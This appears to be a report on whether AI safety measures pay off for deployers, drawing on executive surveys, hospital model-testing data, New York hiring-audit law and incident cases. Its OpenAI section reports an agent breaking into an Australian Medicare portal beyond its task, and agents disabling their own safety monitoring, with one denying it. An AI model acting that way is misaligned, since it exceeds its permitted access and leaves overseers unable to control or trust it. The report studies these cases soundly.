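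Higher returns may also lead companies to adopt safety measures. A company whose AI makes money can afford a monitoring team, while one whose AI earns less than expected may cut its reviewers first. Executives would then report the pattern that EY found even if safety measures never raised returns. The consultants' evidence that safety pays is therefore equally consistent with the worry that pressure for returns leads companies to neglect safety.

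Self-reporting is a further difficulty because the same executive reports both the measures and the results, and one who is proud of the company's AI programme may overstate both. Monitoring might also lead a company to report savings that the monitoring did not cause. A company that tracks its agents in real time has figures to report, while one that lacks them may have saved just as much without knowing it. McKinsey's high performers are twice as likely as others to have a defined process for measuring what AI achieves.

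In EY's survey, almost all respondents (99%) said that their companies had lost money through AI-related risks, with an average loss of about $4.4 million. Companies that had lost more than $10 million had an average of 4.5 of ten appropriate controls in place, while those that had lost $1 million or less had 6.4. Company size should produce the opposite pattern, because large companies tend to have both more controls and more to lose. Controls plausibly prevented some losses, but badly managed companies might also have few controls and large losses for unrelated reasons. EY also found that companies with a defined set of responsible-AI principles experienced 30% fewer risks. Since principles alone don't stop an AI agent from paying a wrong refund, this result suggests that the companies also differed in how well they were managed.

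Even if controls prevented all these losses, they would explain little of the difference in revenue. A loss of $4.4 million is 0.44% of revenue for a company with $1 billion in revenue, and a smaller share for every larger company in the sample. Avoiding that loss could well lead an executive to report cost savings, which may be why that association is stronger. Better revenue growth would have to come from something else, such as greater customer trust, and EY didn't measure whether it did.

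The surveys' sponsors, EY and PwC, sell help with responsible AI, so they gain if readers believe it increases returns. EY calls the relationship between the two "symbiotic", which leaves the direction open, but then advises companies to adopt more responsible-AI measures to increase their returns. The sponsors' interest affects which numbers they emphasize, though it doesn't make the numbers false. EY asked about ten measures and singled out monitoring and oversight committees after what it describes as digging deeper into the data. With 975 respondents, chance alone is unlikely to produce gaps this large, but choosing the strongest of many associations tends to exaggerate their size.

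Some safety measures probably pay for themselves, and none of these objections shows otherwise. But the surveys can't show which measures do, or for whom. They also leave out what the measures cost, so no one can calculate ROI from them.

### How to measure the effect

A company could test some safeguards on its own customers. A retailer, for example, could send a random half of its chats through a new filter for six months and compare refunds, complaints, repeat purchases and staff time between the halves. Random assignment would make the two groups alike in everything except the filter, and with thousands of chats a day, the retailer would be able to detect even small effects. The test would miss benefits that reach the whole company at once, such as a better reputation or a lower chance of a large data leak.

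To measure the effects of monitoring, an industry body or a government could offer it free to a random half of the companies that apply. After two years, researchers would compare all the companies that received the offer, including those that declined it, with all those that didn't, because companies that accept are probably better managed than those that decline. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference as large as that between 43% and 59%, the study would need about 150 companies in each group. If the offer changed the behavior of only half the companies that received it, the difference would shrink to eight percentage points, and each group would need about 600. The researchers should take results from accounts and incident logs instead of executives' impressions, and register their main comparisons in advance.

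Where researchers can't randomise, they may be able to use a legal threshold instead. If a law required monitoring only in companies with at least 250 employees, they could compare companies just above and just below that size, which should otherwise be similar. They would need to check that companies didn't stay small to avoid the rule and that no other legal duty began at the same size.

Either design would show a measure's average effect on companies that adopt it because of the offer or the law. That is more useful than the average among companies that already have it, since those that expected the largest gains probably bought it first. Researchers could also offer the monitoring free to some companies, at half price to others and at full price to the rest. The share accepting at each price would show how strongly cost limits adoption. Researchers could then check whether companies whose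 AI had not yet turned a profit were the first to drop out as the price rose.

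## Records of hospitals and New York employers

Two groups of deployers provide better records than the surveys of executives do. US hospitals file cost reports with Medicare, the public insurance programme for older people, so researchers can compare how hospitals test AI with how much money they make. Employers in New York City have had to publish bias audits of certain hiring software since July 2023, so anyone can look for them.

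### How many hospitals test their models

Hospitals used predictive models long before chatbots. A typical model uses a patient's electronic health record to estimate the risk of a fall or of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. A model that works well where its developer trained it may work badly at a hospital with different patients. Local evaluation means testing the model on the hospital's own data.

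The American Hospital Association, a trade body, first asked hospitals about predictive AI in its 2023 technology survey. Nong and colleagues analysed the answers in *Health Affairs*. According to Fierce Healthcare's *Not enough hospitals are testing their predictive AI models for accuracy, bias*, 65% of more than 2,400 hospitals used predictive models. Of those that did, 61% had tested the models locally for accuracy and 44% for bias, where a model works worse for some groups of patients than for others.

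This doesn't mean that 39% tested nothing. ONC, the federal office for health information technology, separates hospitals that tested all or most of their models from those that tested only some or a few:

| Share of hospitals using predictive AI | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Tested all or most models for accuracy | 63% | 71% |
| Tested some or few for accuracy | 17% | 11% |
| Tested all or most models for bias | 44% | 57% |
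| Tested some or few for bias | 29% | 17% |

The figures from Nong and colleagues match the rows for all or most models, so they almost certainly counted hospitals that tested all or most of their models. The share of hospitals that tested at least a few models barely changed between the two years. The improvement came from hospitals that tested more of their models.

In 2024, roughly 3% of hospitals said that none of their models had been tested for accuracy, and roughly 5% said the same about bias. About 15% didn't know whether anyone had tested their models for accuracy, and 21% didn't know about bias. These gaps in knowledge are striking because the AHA asks for answers from the person who knows most about the hospital's information technology. Only 3% of hospitals said that nobody was accountable for evaluating models, and 74% named more than one responsible body, so a lack of committees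 doesn't explain the gaps.

Everson, Nong and Richwine (2025), in *Uptake of Generative AI Integrated With Electronic Health Records in US Hospitals*, report lower testing rates from the same 2024 survey, 65.6% for accuracy and 52.9% for bias. They include hospitals whose models run outside the health record, while ONC counts only those with models linked to it. The share of all hospitals that tested most of their models is the same in both analyses. In ONC's data, 71% of hospitals used models and 71% of those tested most of them for accuracy, which is 50% of all hospitals. In the other analysis, 76% used models and 65.6% of those tested most of them, which is also 50%. For bias, the share is 40% in both. The wider definition therefore adds hospitals that use models, but hardly any that test most of them.

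All these rates are probably somewhat too high. Only 51% of hospitals answered in 2024, and Huang, Lyu and colleagues (2025) found in *Adoption of Machine Learning in US Hospital Electronic Health Record Systems* that the hospitals that didn't answer were more often small, rural and independent. Researchers give more weight to the small and rural hospitals that did answer, but this can't correct for differences that nobody measured. A hospital with time to fill in a long questionnaire may also have more time to test its models. Nobody checked the tests either, so a quick look at 50 patients counts as much as a study of 50,000.

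### Why hospital chains test more

Nong and colleagues found that local testing was more common in hospitals that had high operating margins, built their own models or belonged to a multi-hospital system. For some of these groups, ONC's figures show the share of model users that tested all or most models over time.

| Type of hospital | Accuracy, 2023 | Accuracy, 2024 | Bias, 2023 | Bias, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
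| Independent | 44% | 41% | 30% | 31% |
| Member of a system | 66% | 76% | 46% | 62% |
| Government-owned | 55% | 53% | 35% | 43% |
| Non-profit | 60% | 72% | 38% | 55% |
| For-profit | 85% | 83% | 85% | 83% |

Lead author Paige Nong hoped the 2024 survey would show whether the divide between rich and poor hospitals was growing, according to the Association of Health Care Journalists' *Hospitals don't always test AI for accuracy and bias, study says* (2025). The gap in accuracy testing between system members and independent hospitals widened from 22 to 35 percentage points in a year, and the gap in bias testing widened from 16 to 31.

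Fixed costs probably explain much of this. The AHA counts a test on data from "your hospital or health system", so a system can test a model once and all its members can report the result. If a test costs $21,000, an independent hospital pays the whole amount, while each member of a 20-hospital system pays about $1,000.

Independent hospitals often avoid the problem of poorly tested AI by not using AI. In 2024, 37% of them had predictive models, compared with 86% of hospitals in health systems. As a result, the share of all hospitals that used models without testing most of them for accuracy was similar in the two groups, at about 22% of independent hospitals and 21% of system members. For bias, the shares were 26% and 33%. A patient at an independent hospital is therefore no more likely to encounter a poorly tested model, but is more likely to miss out on a useful one. In Tradeoffs' *Lots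 of hospitals using AI, few testing for bias* (2025), Nong calls using poorly tested models and going without them the "two bad choices" of hospitals with few resources.

For-profit hospitals tested the most, although they might seem the most likely to skip an expense with no visible return. This evidence is weaker than it looks because the 222 for-profit hospitals in the 2024 sample may represent only a handful of separate decisions. Their rates for accuracy and bias were identical in both years, which suggests that a few large chains gave the same answers for all their hospitals.

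### Do higher margins cause testing?

A hospital with money to spare can hire someone to test its models, so the link between margins and testing may well be causal. But hospitals with high margins also tend to have other advantages that make testing easier. In *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals*, Richwine, Everson and Nong (2026) found that the fifth of hospitals with the highest margins in the 2025 survey were 15 percentage points more likely than other users of predictive models to have built some of their own, after adjusting for size, ownership and system membership. A team that can build a model can usually test one. Money would still be the cause if it paid for that team, but good management could instead explain both the high margins and the recruitment of good data scientists.

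Location and patients matter too. KFF's *Hospital margins rebounded in 2023* notes that rural hospitals and those with many patients on Medicaid, the public insurance programme for people on low incomes, were struggling more than others. Rural hospitals also find it harder to recruit specialists, so a low margin may partly be a proxy for a staff shortage that extra money wouldn't quickly fix. It is less plausible that testing raises margins, because a few model tests can hardly change a whole hospital's finances.

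Hospitals that buy their models may also leave the testing to the vendor. Tsoy's model predicts this when the vendor's work is a good substitute for the hospital's own, but it often isn't. Nong says in McDill (2025), *New study analyzes hospitals' use of AI-assisted predictive tools*, that developers may have designed "off the shelf" products for a very different patient population. The survey doesn't show whether a hospital that skips the local test is relying on its vendor or has no one able to do the test.

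Money alone doesn't ensure thorough review of AI tools. Before the national survey, Nong interviewed leaders at 13 academic medical centres, which are among the best-equipped hospitals in the country. Some had a committee that reviewed every AI tool, while at others a single person decided. Only four of the 13 described considering equity in these reviews.

Hospitals with higher margins also buy more AI. Everson and colleagues found that among hospitals that used generative AI in 2024 or planned to within a year, those with the highest margins were 6 percentage points more likely to be using it already. Extra money could therefore increase both testing and the number of untested tools.

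A better test would use a change in margins that had nothing to do with how well a hospital was run. KFF mentions possible cuts to Medicaid, and a proposal to pay the same price for a service wherever patients receive it, with the savings going to rural and other financially struggling hospitals. If either happened, researchers could compare hospitals that depended heavily on the affected payments with hospitals that didn't, before and after the change. They would have to track AI use as well as testing, because a hospital that stopped using its models would no longer count as a user that failed to test.

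Even a clear causal effect of margins would be weak evidence of pressure from investors, because only 13% of US hospitals are for-profit. About 67% are non-profit and 20% belong to state or local governments. A non-profit hospital has no shareholders, but it still has to cover its costs. If it skips a test because it can't find $21,000, the test might still have been well worth the cost. A company with plenty of cash that skips the same test has presumably decided that the money would earn more elsewhere. A grant would help the hospital but might not change the company's decision.

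Hospitals themselves cite a shortage of money. In a letter to the US health department, the AHA (2026) argues that payments for AI should cover the time clinicians spend validating its outputs and the cost of testing after launch. It adds that vendors must be responsible for the continuing integrity of their products, and that rural and other small hospitals may lack the staff for ongoing measurement. As a trade body asking for higher payments, the AHA has reason to stress costs, but its account of small hospitals agrees with the survey.

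### Growth where hospitals bear less of the harm

Hospitals have expanded their use of predictive AI fastest in administration. Among those with predictive models, the share using them for billing rose from 36% in 2023 to 61% in 2024, and the share using them for scheduling rose from 51% to 67%. The published 2025 figures are percentages of all hospitals, so the table converts the earlier figures to the same base.

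| Share of all hospitals using predictive AI for | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risks of hospitalised patients | 61% | 65% | 70% |
| Scheduling | 34% | 48% | 53% |
| Billing | 24% | 43% | 53% |

The last column is only roughly comparable, because it includes models outside the health record and the AHA had changed its questions.

Nong is more worried about these uses than about clinical ones. If a model misses a case of sepsis, the hospital may face a malpractice suit, and its lawyers and quality managers watch for such errors. Nong sees no comparable liability or oversight for a model that sends patients to a collections agency sooner. The hospital therefore bears a smaller share of the loss.

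Clinicians at the University of California, San Francisco, encountered a scheduling tool that used characteristics including ethnicity, financial class and body mass index to predict which patients would miss their appointments, according to the Association of Health Care Journalists. The software then double-booked those patients' slots, and if both patients came, each got less time. The hospital gains from a full schedule, while patients are harmed by the tool's mistakes. The tool would have seemed successful if judged only by how many slots stayed empty. The health system decided against double-booking and instead offered likely absentees flexible times, video appointments and help with transport.

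Nong and colleagues found that hospitals predicting inpatient risks were more likely to test their models locally than those using AI for billing or outpatient follow-up. They suggest that hospitals may wrongly regard administrative tools as low-risk. But hospitals that judged the risks correctly would show the same pattern if they bore only a small share of the losses from these tools' errors. The AHA also asks what share of all its models a hospital has tested, not which ones, so the answers don't show whether the billing models in particular went untested. In 2023, 92% of hospitals using AI predicted inpatient risks, so those that didn't are a small and perhaps unusual group.

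The gap between accuracy and bias testing has a similar explanation. A hospital benefits directly when its sepsis model is accurate, whereas much of the harm from bias falls on particular groups of patients. Bias is also harder to measure. If a model detects 70% of sepsis cases in a hospital's records of 200 sepsis patients, the hospital can estimate the detection rate to within about 6 percentage points. If 20 of those patients belong to a minority group, the estimate for that group is uncertain by about 20 points, so the hospital could easily overlook a serious difference. A small hospital might need many years of records to do better, and pooling data with other hospitals would help it more than a stronger incentive would.

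### Generative AI spread before anyone published test results

Richwine and colleagues found that 77% of hospitals used generative AI in 2025. The figure for a year earlier covers only generative AI built into the health record. Use of that kind nearly doubled, from 31.5% to 61%, slightly more than the 56% that hospitals' own plans had implied. The most common use, at 73% of hospitals, was software that listens to a consultation and drafts the clinical note.

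Hospitals that tested their predictive models most thoroughly tended to adopt generative AI later. Everson and colleagues examined whether each hospital tested most of its predictive models for accuracy, tested them for bias, and monitored them after launch. Of the hospitals that did all three, 40% already used generative AI in 2024 and another 40% planned to within a year. Of those that did only one, 61% already used it. Among hospitals that either used generative AI or planned to soon, those that did all three were 12 percentage points less likely to have started, after adjustment for hospital characteristics.

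Caution may have delayed adoption at these hospitals by some months, but testing everything and adopting early could also both depend on something else, such as which products a hospital's vendor had ready. Customers of Epic, the largest supplier of electronic health records, were three times as likely to be early users as customers of Oracle. Hospitals that did none of the three were also slow, with only 28% using generative AI in 2024, so a lack of testing didn't by itself lead to fast adoption.

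For its 2025 survey, the AHA (2025) added separate questions on whether hospitals had tested their generative tools for accuracy and bias and monitored them after launch. It also asked for the share of tools for which the hospital had information on how the developer had built and tested them. Richwine and colleagues report which hospitals use AI, what they use it for and where they get it, but not how many test it. Testing rates for predictive models can't be used instead, because generative tools are more expensive to test. A sepsis prediction can eventually be checked against what happened to the patient, but a clinician has to read each drafted note and compare it with what the patient said.

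More recent evidence gives little reason to assume that testing has kept up. Williamsport Sun-Gazette's *AI adoption by health systems is outpacing governance, infrastructure and strategy* (2026) describes a report by the hospital group UPMC and the firm KLAS Research that found significant gaps in validation, testing environments and the measurement of success. In Fierce Healthcare's *Health system AI adoption surges in 2026 with execs reporting increased ROI* (2026), Trish Rivard, head of the market-research firm Eliciting Insights, says health systems are adopting AI to address staff shortages and "financial pressures". Of the 120 health systems her firm surveyed, 75% used at least one AI application, up from 59% in 2025.

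### New York's bias audits

Hospitals mostly decide for themselves whether to test a model locally. New York City's Local Law 144 formally gives employers less choice. It applies to software that scores or ranks candidates for a job or promotion. An employer may use such a tool only if an independent auditor has checked it for bias by sex, race and ethnicity within the past year. The employer must also post a summary of the results and tell candidates that it uses the tool.

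The auditor calculates an impact ratio, which is a group's selection rate divided by the highest group's rate. If a tool advances 40% of men and 30% of women, the ratio for women is 30/40, or 0.75. US regulators have long treated a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of possible discrimination, but Local Law 144 sets no minimum. It requires employers to measure and publish the ratio but not to improve it. Other laws still prohibit discrimination.

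In *Null Compliance*, Wright and colleagues (2024) had 155 student investigators look for audits and notices from 391 employers. They found audits from 18 employers (4.6%) and notices from 13 (3.3%).

A missing audit doesn't prove a violation, because the employer may not use such software or may use software that the law doesn't cover. The city's rules cover a tool only if its output is the sole criterion, weighs more than any other criterion or overrides a human's conclusion. An employer whose recruiters treat the score as one factor among several can decide that the law doesn't apply, and it doesn't have to tell anyone. Wright and colleagues call this situation "null compliance".

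The true compliance rate could therefore be anywhere from below 5%, if all 391 employers used covered tools, to 100%, if only the 18 that posted audits did. If a fifth of the 391 used them, the rate was 23%. Hospital surveys avoid this problem because they first identify which hospitals use AI.

The employers' discretion also affects which results become public. Nearly all the audits the students found had impact ratios above 0.8. The tools may be that even-handed, but an employer with a poor result could also drop the tool, or give its recruiters more say so that the law no longer applied, and publish nothing. The published audits are therefore a poor guide to the tools in use.

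Employers get a low return on complying with the audit requirement. They have to pay for the audit, and a bad result could help a rejected candidate sue. Their main gain is avoiding a fine, which depends on whether anyone notices that the audit is missing.

In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller published an audit of the city's enforcement of the law. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, which enforces it, had reviewed 32 companies and found one problem. The Comptroller's auditors reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential violations. Fewer than 17 companies may have broken the law, since one company can account for several violations and outsiders often can't tell whether a tool is covered. But if most of the 17 were real violations, the city missed nearly all of them.

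The department also relied mainly on complaints to start investigations. Candidates can complain only if they know that software assessed them, and many would learn this only from the notice that the employer failed to post. Employers that post no notice are therefore the least likely to attract complaints. The Comptroller can criticise this but can't fine employers, so only the city can penalise them. As long as the city detects so few violations, even a much larger fine would add little to an employer's expected loss.

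The city could remove most of the ambiguity by requiring every employer above a certain size to declare each year whether it uses hiring software and, if so, why it considers the software exempt. Failing to file would be a violation, and inspectors could check a random sample of the exemptions. The form would cost an employer far less than an audit, and researchers would know how many employers should have published one.

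## What incident reports reveal about skipped measures

Outsiders couldn't tell whether most New York employers had skipped an audit or didn't need one. After a serious failure, investigators sometimes get access to internal documents and can find out which measure a company left out, and occasionally why. The table lists seven such omissions at three companies.

| Company | Measure missing or weakened | Reason given |
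|---|---|---|
| Uber | Second person in each self-driving test car | Allowed more test cars; a tablet had simplified the second person's task |
| Uber | Volvo's automatic emergency braking | Radar interference; the brakes couldn't rank commands from two systems |
| Uber | Immediate hard braking by Uber's own software | Avoiding false alarms |
| Uber | Regular review of videos of the drivers | None |
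| Rite Aid | Accuracy tests of its facial recognition | None |
| Rite Aid | Tracking of false alarms | None |
| OpenAI | Usual safeguards on an internal agent | None |

Only the first reason is about getting more out of the same resources. Any claim that money caused the last four gaps is an inference.

### Uber's test car

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car driving itself through Tempe, Arizona, hit and killed a 49-year-old woman who was pushing a bicycle across the road. The most detailed account is *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), a US federal agency that investigates accidents without assigning legal blame.

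The car's sensors detected the woman 5.6 seconds before the impact. The software classified her alternately as a vehicle, a bicycle and something else, and discarded her earlier positions at each change. Uber hadn't programmed it to allow for people crossing outside a crosswalk, so it never predicted her path correctly. It detected the danger only 1.2 seconds before impact. Uber had set it to wait one second before braking hard, in case of a false alarm, and not to brake hard at all if that could no longer prevent the crash. The car therefore sounded an alarm, began to slow gradually and hit her at 39 mph.

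That made the operator in the driver's seat the last safeguard. Her phone account was streaming a television show throughout the drive, and she looked down for five of the last six seconds before the crash. The NTSB estimates that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to react, and it names her distraction as the probable cause. The contributing factors it lists include Uber's poor risk assessment, weak oversight of operators and lack of measures against complacency, the tendency of people to stop watching a machine that rarely fails.

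Until the autumn of 2017, each car carried two people, one to watch the road and one to note unusual events on a laptop. Uber then installed a tablet simple enough for the operator to use alone and removed the second person. It told investigators that this was an operational decision that allowed it to increase the number of test cars. With one person per car, the same staff could run up to twice as many. But the second person had also helped watch the road, and their presence had reminded the operator to do her job, safety benefits that a manager who considered only the note-taking would have missed.

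This is the clearest case here of a company giving up a safeguard for more output. It doesn't prove that Uber did this to save money, because Uber didn't describe the decision that way and the NTSB doesn't report what the second operators cost.

Uber switched off Volvo's automatic braking because its radar used the same frequencies as Uber's, and because the brakes had no rule for which company's system took priority. By the time road tests resumed, nine months after the crash, Uber had solved the first problem by changing its radar's frequency, and the two companies had solved the second by agreeing on which system should have priority in which circumstances. Before the crash, Uber may have judged this work too expensive or too slow, or it may never have considered it.

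Video review would have been cheap, since Uber already had cameras filming its operators, but supervisors rarely watched the recordings. On the night of the crash, the operator spent 34% of the time the car was moving looking down toward where she had put her phone. A supervisor who checked ten random moments of that drive would have had a 98% chance of catching her looking down at least once. Uber employed 254 operators in Tempe, so watching ten minutes of video per operator each week would have taken about 42 hours a week, roughly one full-time job. Uber had no safety department to argue for that job, and its head of operations also served as safety manager.

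The company had little warning before the crash. Its cars had driven the route about 50,000 times. They had been in 37 crashes and other incidents in self-driving mode since September 2016, but in 33 of these another vehicle had hit the test car, and none involved a test car hitting a person. But by the 3/n rule, 50,000 trips without a death can't rule out a rate of about one death in 17,000 trips.

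Uber stopped all its road tests the day after the crash. Arizona suspended its permission a week later, and the company closed its Tempe operation in May. When it resumed testing in December 2018, it limited its cars to a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh and a top speed of 25 mph. It put the second person back in each car, left Volvo's braking on and removed the one-second delay. It also bought cameras that sound a chime and send a report to a supervisor when the operator looks away for several seconds, and set up a separate safety department.

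### Rite Aid's watchlist

Rite Aid, a US pharmacy chain, used facial recognition in some of its stores to spot people it suspected of shoplifting or other crimes. The software compared everyone who came in with a watchlist of at least tens of thousands of people and sent an alert to employees' phones when it found a match. Employees had instructions to approach most people on the list, ask them to leave and call the police if they refused. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC, 2023), a US consumer-protection agency, alleges in a complaint that thousands of these matches were wrong. Rite Aid settled, so no court tested the allegations.

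According to the FTC, Rite Aid never asked its first vendor whether anyone had tested the software for accuracy, although the vendor's contract disclaimed all responsibility for misidentification. Rite Aid ran a pilot in a few stores but didn't measure how often the alerts were wrong. It then switched to a second vendor and again asked for no test results. The new software let employees record whether a match was correct, and company policy required them to do so, but between December 2019 and July 2020 they recorded nothing for about two-thirds of alerts.

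Many of the errors would have been easy to find. In those eight months, more than 5,000 alerts came from stores over 100 miles from the one that had put the person on the list. One entry produced more than 900 alerts in five days, in over 130 stores across the country. Another, from a store in the Bronx, produced more than 1,000, nearly all in or near Los Angeles. Rite Aid could have caught such cases with a rule that used only the time and place of each alert to flag the same face on opposite coasts within a day.

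Rite Aid employees followed customers around the store, searched them, accused them in front of others or made them leave. They stopped and searched an 11-year-old girl. They called the police about a Black woman whom the facial recognition software had matched with a picture of "a white lady with blonde hair". About 60% of the stores with facial recognition were in areas where white people weren't the largest group, compared with about 20% of all Rite Aid stores. Alerts in mainly Black or Asian areas were also more likely to have low confidence scores, but Rite Aid never tested whether the software worked worse for some groups.

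In its account of these failures, the FTC doesn't allege that Rite Aid skipped tests to save money. It does quote an internal presentation in favour of expanding the programme, which listed a single risk, "media attention and customer acceptance". That was a risk to the company, and the presentation didn't mention the risk to customers whom the software mistook for thieves. This looks like an externality. But a company that has never measured its false alarms may also not know how much harm it is doing, in which case making it bear more of the loss wouldn't be enough to change its decision.

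Rite Aid also had a reason to want more alerts. It trained its security staff to "push for as many enrollments as possible", and each extra name on the watchlist created another chance of a false match. Enforcing its policy on picture quality would have shortened the watchlist, but employees regularly added blurred or badly lit images.

The settlement bars Rite Aid from using facial recognition for surveillance for five years and requires comprehensive safeguards when it deploys other automated systems, Progressive Grocer reports. The ban probably changed little, since the company says in Axios' *Rite Aid faces 5-year facial recognition ban* (2023) that it had stopped using the technology more than three years earlier, before the investigation began. Rite Aid had also filed for bankruptcy two months before the complaint, and a bankrupt company has little left to lose from further damages,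 as Shavell's model predicts.

### OpenAI's own agents

OpenAI is a deployer as well as a provider when it runs its own agents. In June 2026, one of these agents broke into an online portal for statistics on Medicare, Australia's public health insurance. *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (Information Age, 2026) gives a timeline based on emails and text messages that the government released to parliament. Someone had asked the agent to research medical spending. After failing to get non-public data from another health agency, it hacked into the portal and retrieved public and non-public files. OpenAI said it had found no evidence that the agent had opened patient records.

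The agent ran without the safeguards typical of OpenAI's public models. A developer can have good reasons for this, such as finding out what a model does without them. The developer then needs another way to contain the agent, such as limiting which outside systems it can reach. Information Age doesn't report why the safeguards were absent, or whether they would have stopped the break-in.

The monitoring was slow. OpenAI's security team had documented the breach by 12 August, 54 days after it happened, following a review of "billions of agent evaluation and training runs". OpenAI took another 29 days to notify Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal. The agency then took almost 36 hours to notice the email, which OpenAI had sent to an address for security tips from the public.

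A large AI company could probably have afforded to check everything sooner. At the prices given earlier, Gemini 4 Neon could check a billion short requests for about $3.3 million, and a small language model could do it for $14,000. An agent's runs are much longer than a customer's question, so the true cost would be higher. Nothing in the timeline suggests that OpenAI delayed the review because of the expense.

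The Australian government bore part of the burden of the incident. Services Australia's analysts worked overnight to investigate the weakness, and the government set up a taskforce and a rapid review. *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (Coker, 2026) reports that the prime minister, Anthony Albanese, criticised OpenAI's response.

In another case, OpenAI had paid for internal safety monitoring, but its agents weakened it while carrying out tasks, and one of them then denied it. The company disclosed this in October 2026, as ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) reports. In the Gordon–Loeb model, a given amount of spending buys a given reduction in risk. If an agent can interfere with its own monitoring, the same spending reduces risk by less, and the company also has to pay to protect the monitoring from the agent.

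### Controls that worked

When a safeguard prevents an accident, there is usually nothing to investigate, so successes tend to appear as details in reports about failures.

Between April 2017 and February 2018, for example, Uber used videos from its cameras to identify 18 operators who had broken its phone policy. It dismissed nine and retrained the other nine. These reviews caught violations, but supervisors usually looked at a video only after a colleague had reported a possible violation, and nobody had reported the operator in the Tempe crash. Human supervision also helped at least once. In one of the earlier incidents, an operator took over to avoid an oncoming vehicle that had entered the car's lane, and hit a parked car instead.

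The best evidence for a single measure comes from re-creating the Tempe crash with Volvo's braking system switched on. Volvo simulated 20 variations of how the pedestrian might have walked. The car avoided her in 17 of them and slowed to less than 10 mph in the other three. Volvo had an interest in this result, and its simulations assumed that the sensors worked perfectly. But Thatcham Research in the UK staged the crash on a closed course, with the same model of car, the same speed and a motorised dummy pushing a bicycle. The car either avoided the dummy or hit it at a much lower speed.

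Such a test keeps everything about the accident the same except the measure in question, so it can show what the measure would have achieved. Companies could do the same for many AI errors at lower cost. A retailer whose agent quoted the wrong refund terms can rerun the conversation with a new filter if it kept a log. It would also have to run the filter on ordinary conversations to find out how often the filter blocks something harmless.

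After Uber removed the one-second delay, it reported no increase in unnecessary hard braking from false alarms. This weakens the original argument for the delay but doesn't refute it, because the cars now drove at no more than 25 mph, down from 45.

### What incident databases leave out

A few well-documented cases can't show how common skipped measures are. Incident databases cover many more events, but only those that became public. In 2026, a swarm of OpenAI agents targeted a German wiki, and OpenAI confirmed the incident only after Reuters reported it, according to Fortune (2026). Unnamed employees told Reuters they had known about it for weeks and that executives had pressured them to keep quiet. OpenAI denied that its lawyers had pressured employees and argued that the AI industry has no standard for disclosing incidents of unintended model behavior.

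Wei and Heim (2025), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, list seven choices that such a standard would have to settle:

- the purpose of the system
- who submits and receives reports
- which types of incident it covers
- whether it includes events that could have caused harm but didn't
- whether anyone enforces reporting
- whether those who report can stay anonymous
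- what happens after a report

The wiki case suggests that enforcement and anonymity matter most for hidden incidents, because the company had reasons to stay silent and employees could reasonably fear speaking openly.

The choice of which incidents to include can change the totals a great deal. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) runs a monitor that finds AI incidents and hazards in news articles. One entry, *OpenAI's ChatGPT and Codex Experience Temporary File Upload Outage* (2026), describes a four-hour fault that caused only inconvenience. Another, *OpenAI CEO Warns of ChatGPT Agent Data Disclosure Risks* (2025), records a warning by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, about what might go wrong. Both are reasonable entries for a monitor that tracks risks, but counting every entry as a failure would treat Altman's warning as something that had already happened.

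Even a complete list of failures would leave out the companies where nothing went wrong. Suppose 10,000 companies run customer-service agents, and 9,000 of them did no testing before launch. If testing achieves nothing and 1% of each group has an incident, there will be 100 incidents, 90 of them at companies that didn't test. If testing halves the risk, the total falls to 95, with 90 still at companies that didn't test. The missing test appears in 90% of reports in the first case and 95% in the second, so someone who read only the reports would probably blame it in both.

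Researchers could tell whether testing halves the risk or does nothing by comparing companies that had incidents with similar companies that had none, as medical researchers compare patients with healthy people. If testing halves the risk, companies that skipped testing outnumber those that tested by 18 to 1 among companies with incidents, and by about 9 to 1 among the rest. Dividing 18 by 9 gives the true effect, a factor of two. If testing does nothing, the ratio is 9 to 1 in both groups.

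This method would still fail if careful companies discovered or reported more of their incidents. A company with no monitoring may never learn that its agent leaked an address, while one with good monitoring finds the leak and reports it, so monitoring would seem to cause leaks.

### An attempt to supply a denominator

*Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) presents an index that compares the growth of incidents with the growth of use from 2023 to 2025 for frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models. The index is an attempt at a measure like deaths per distance driven, which governments use for road safety. The lead author works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which has a commercial interest in showing that insurers can cover AI.

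The incident side averages four series, each set to 1 in its first year where possible. One counts reports in the AI Incident Database, a public collection based on press coverage and voluntary submissions. Another counts lawsuits, and the other two draw on OpenAI's and Anthropic's disclosures, such as banned accounts and reports of child abuse material. The usage side combines the number of people using Gemini and ChatGPT, daily ChatGPT messages, the number of tokens models process, and companies' spending on access to models. Trout and colleagues count spending twice so that consumer use doesn't dominate the result.

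| Comparison | Growth in incidents | Growth in use | Ratio at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full index, 2023–2025 | 3.8 times | 19.3 times | 20% |
| Database reports and company spending, 2023–2025 | about 2 times | 25 times | 9% |
| Lawsuits and company spending, 2023–2025 | about 3 times | 25 times | 12% |
| OpenAI's moderation and ChatGPT messages, 2024–2025 | 5.1 times | 5.8 times | 88% |

On the full index, incidents per unit of use fell by about 80% in two years. Trout and colleagues recalculated the ratio 45 times, leaving out one or two series each time, and it fell in all but one version. That version left out both the database and the lawsuits, so it counted incidents only from the companies' disclosures. The ratio rose sharply in it, partly because those disclosures have almost no data for 2023.

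These checks show that the result doesn't depend on any single series, but they can't detect a bias that several series share. Press attention probably creates such a bias. When companies spend 25 times as much on AI, newspapers won't print 25 times as many stories about AI errors, and an error that made headlines in 2023 may no longer be news in 2025. Trout and colleagues suspect that growing underreporting outweighs the effect of greater public interest in AI. Underreporting could account for the whole fall in the index only if the share of incidents that get counted had dropped to a fifth of its earlier level, for example from 50% to 10%. That is a large drop, but nobody has measured the share in either year.

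The last row of the table uses figures from the same company on both sides, and it shows by far the smallest improvement, about 12% in one year. It has its own problem, because a company that invests more in detection finds more violations even if users behave no worse. It also mainly covers misuse by ChatGPT's users, so it provides little evidence about mistakes by a retailer's agent.

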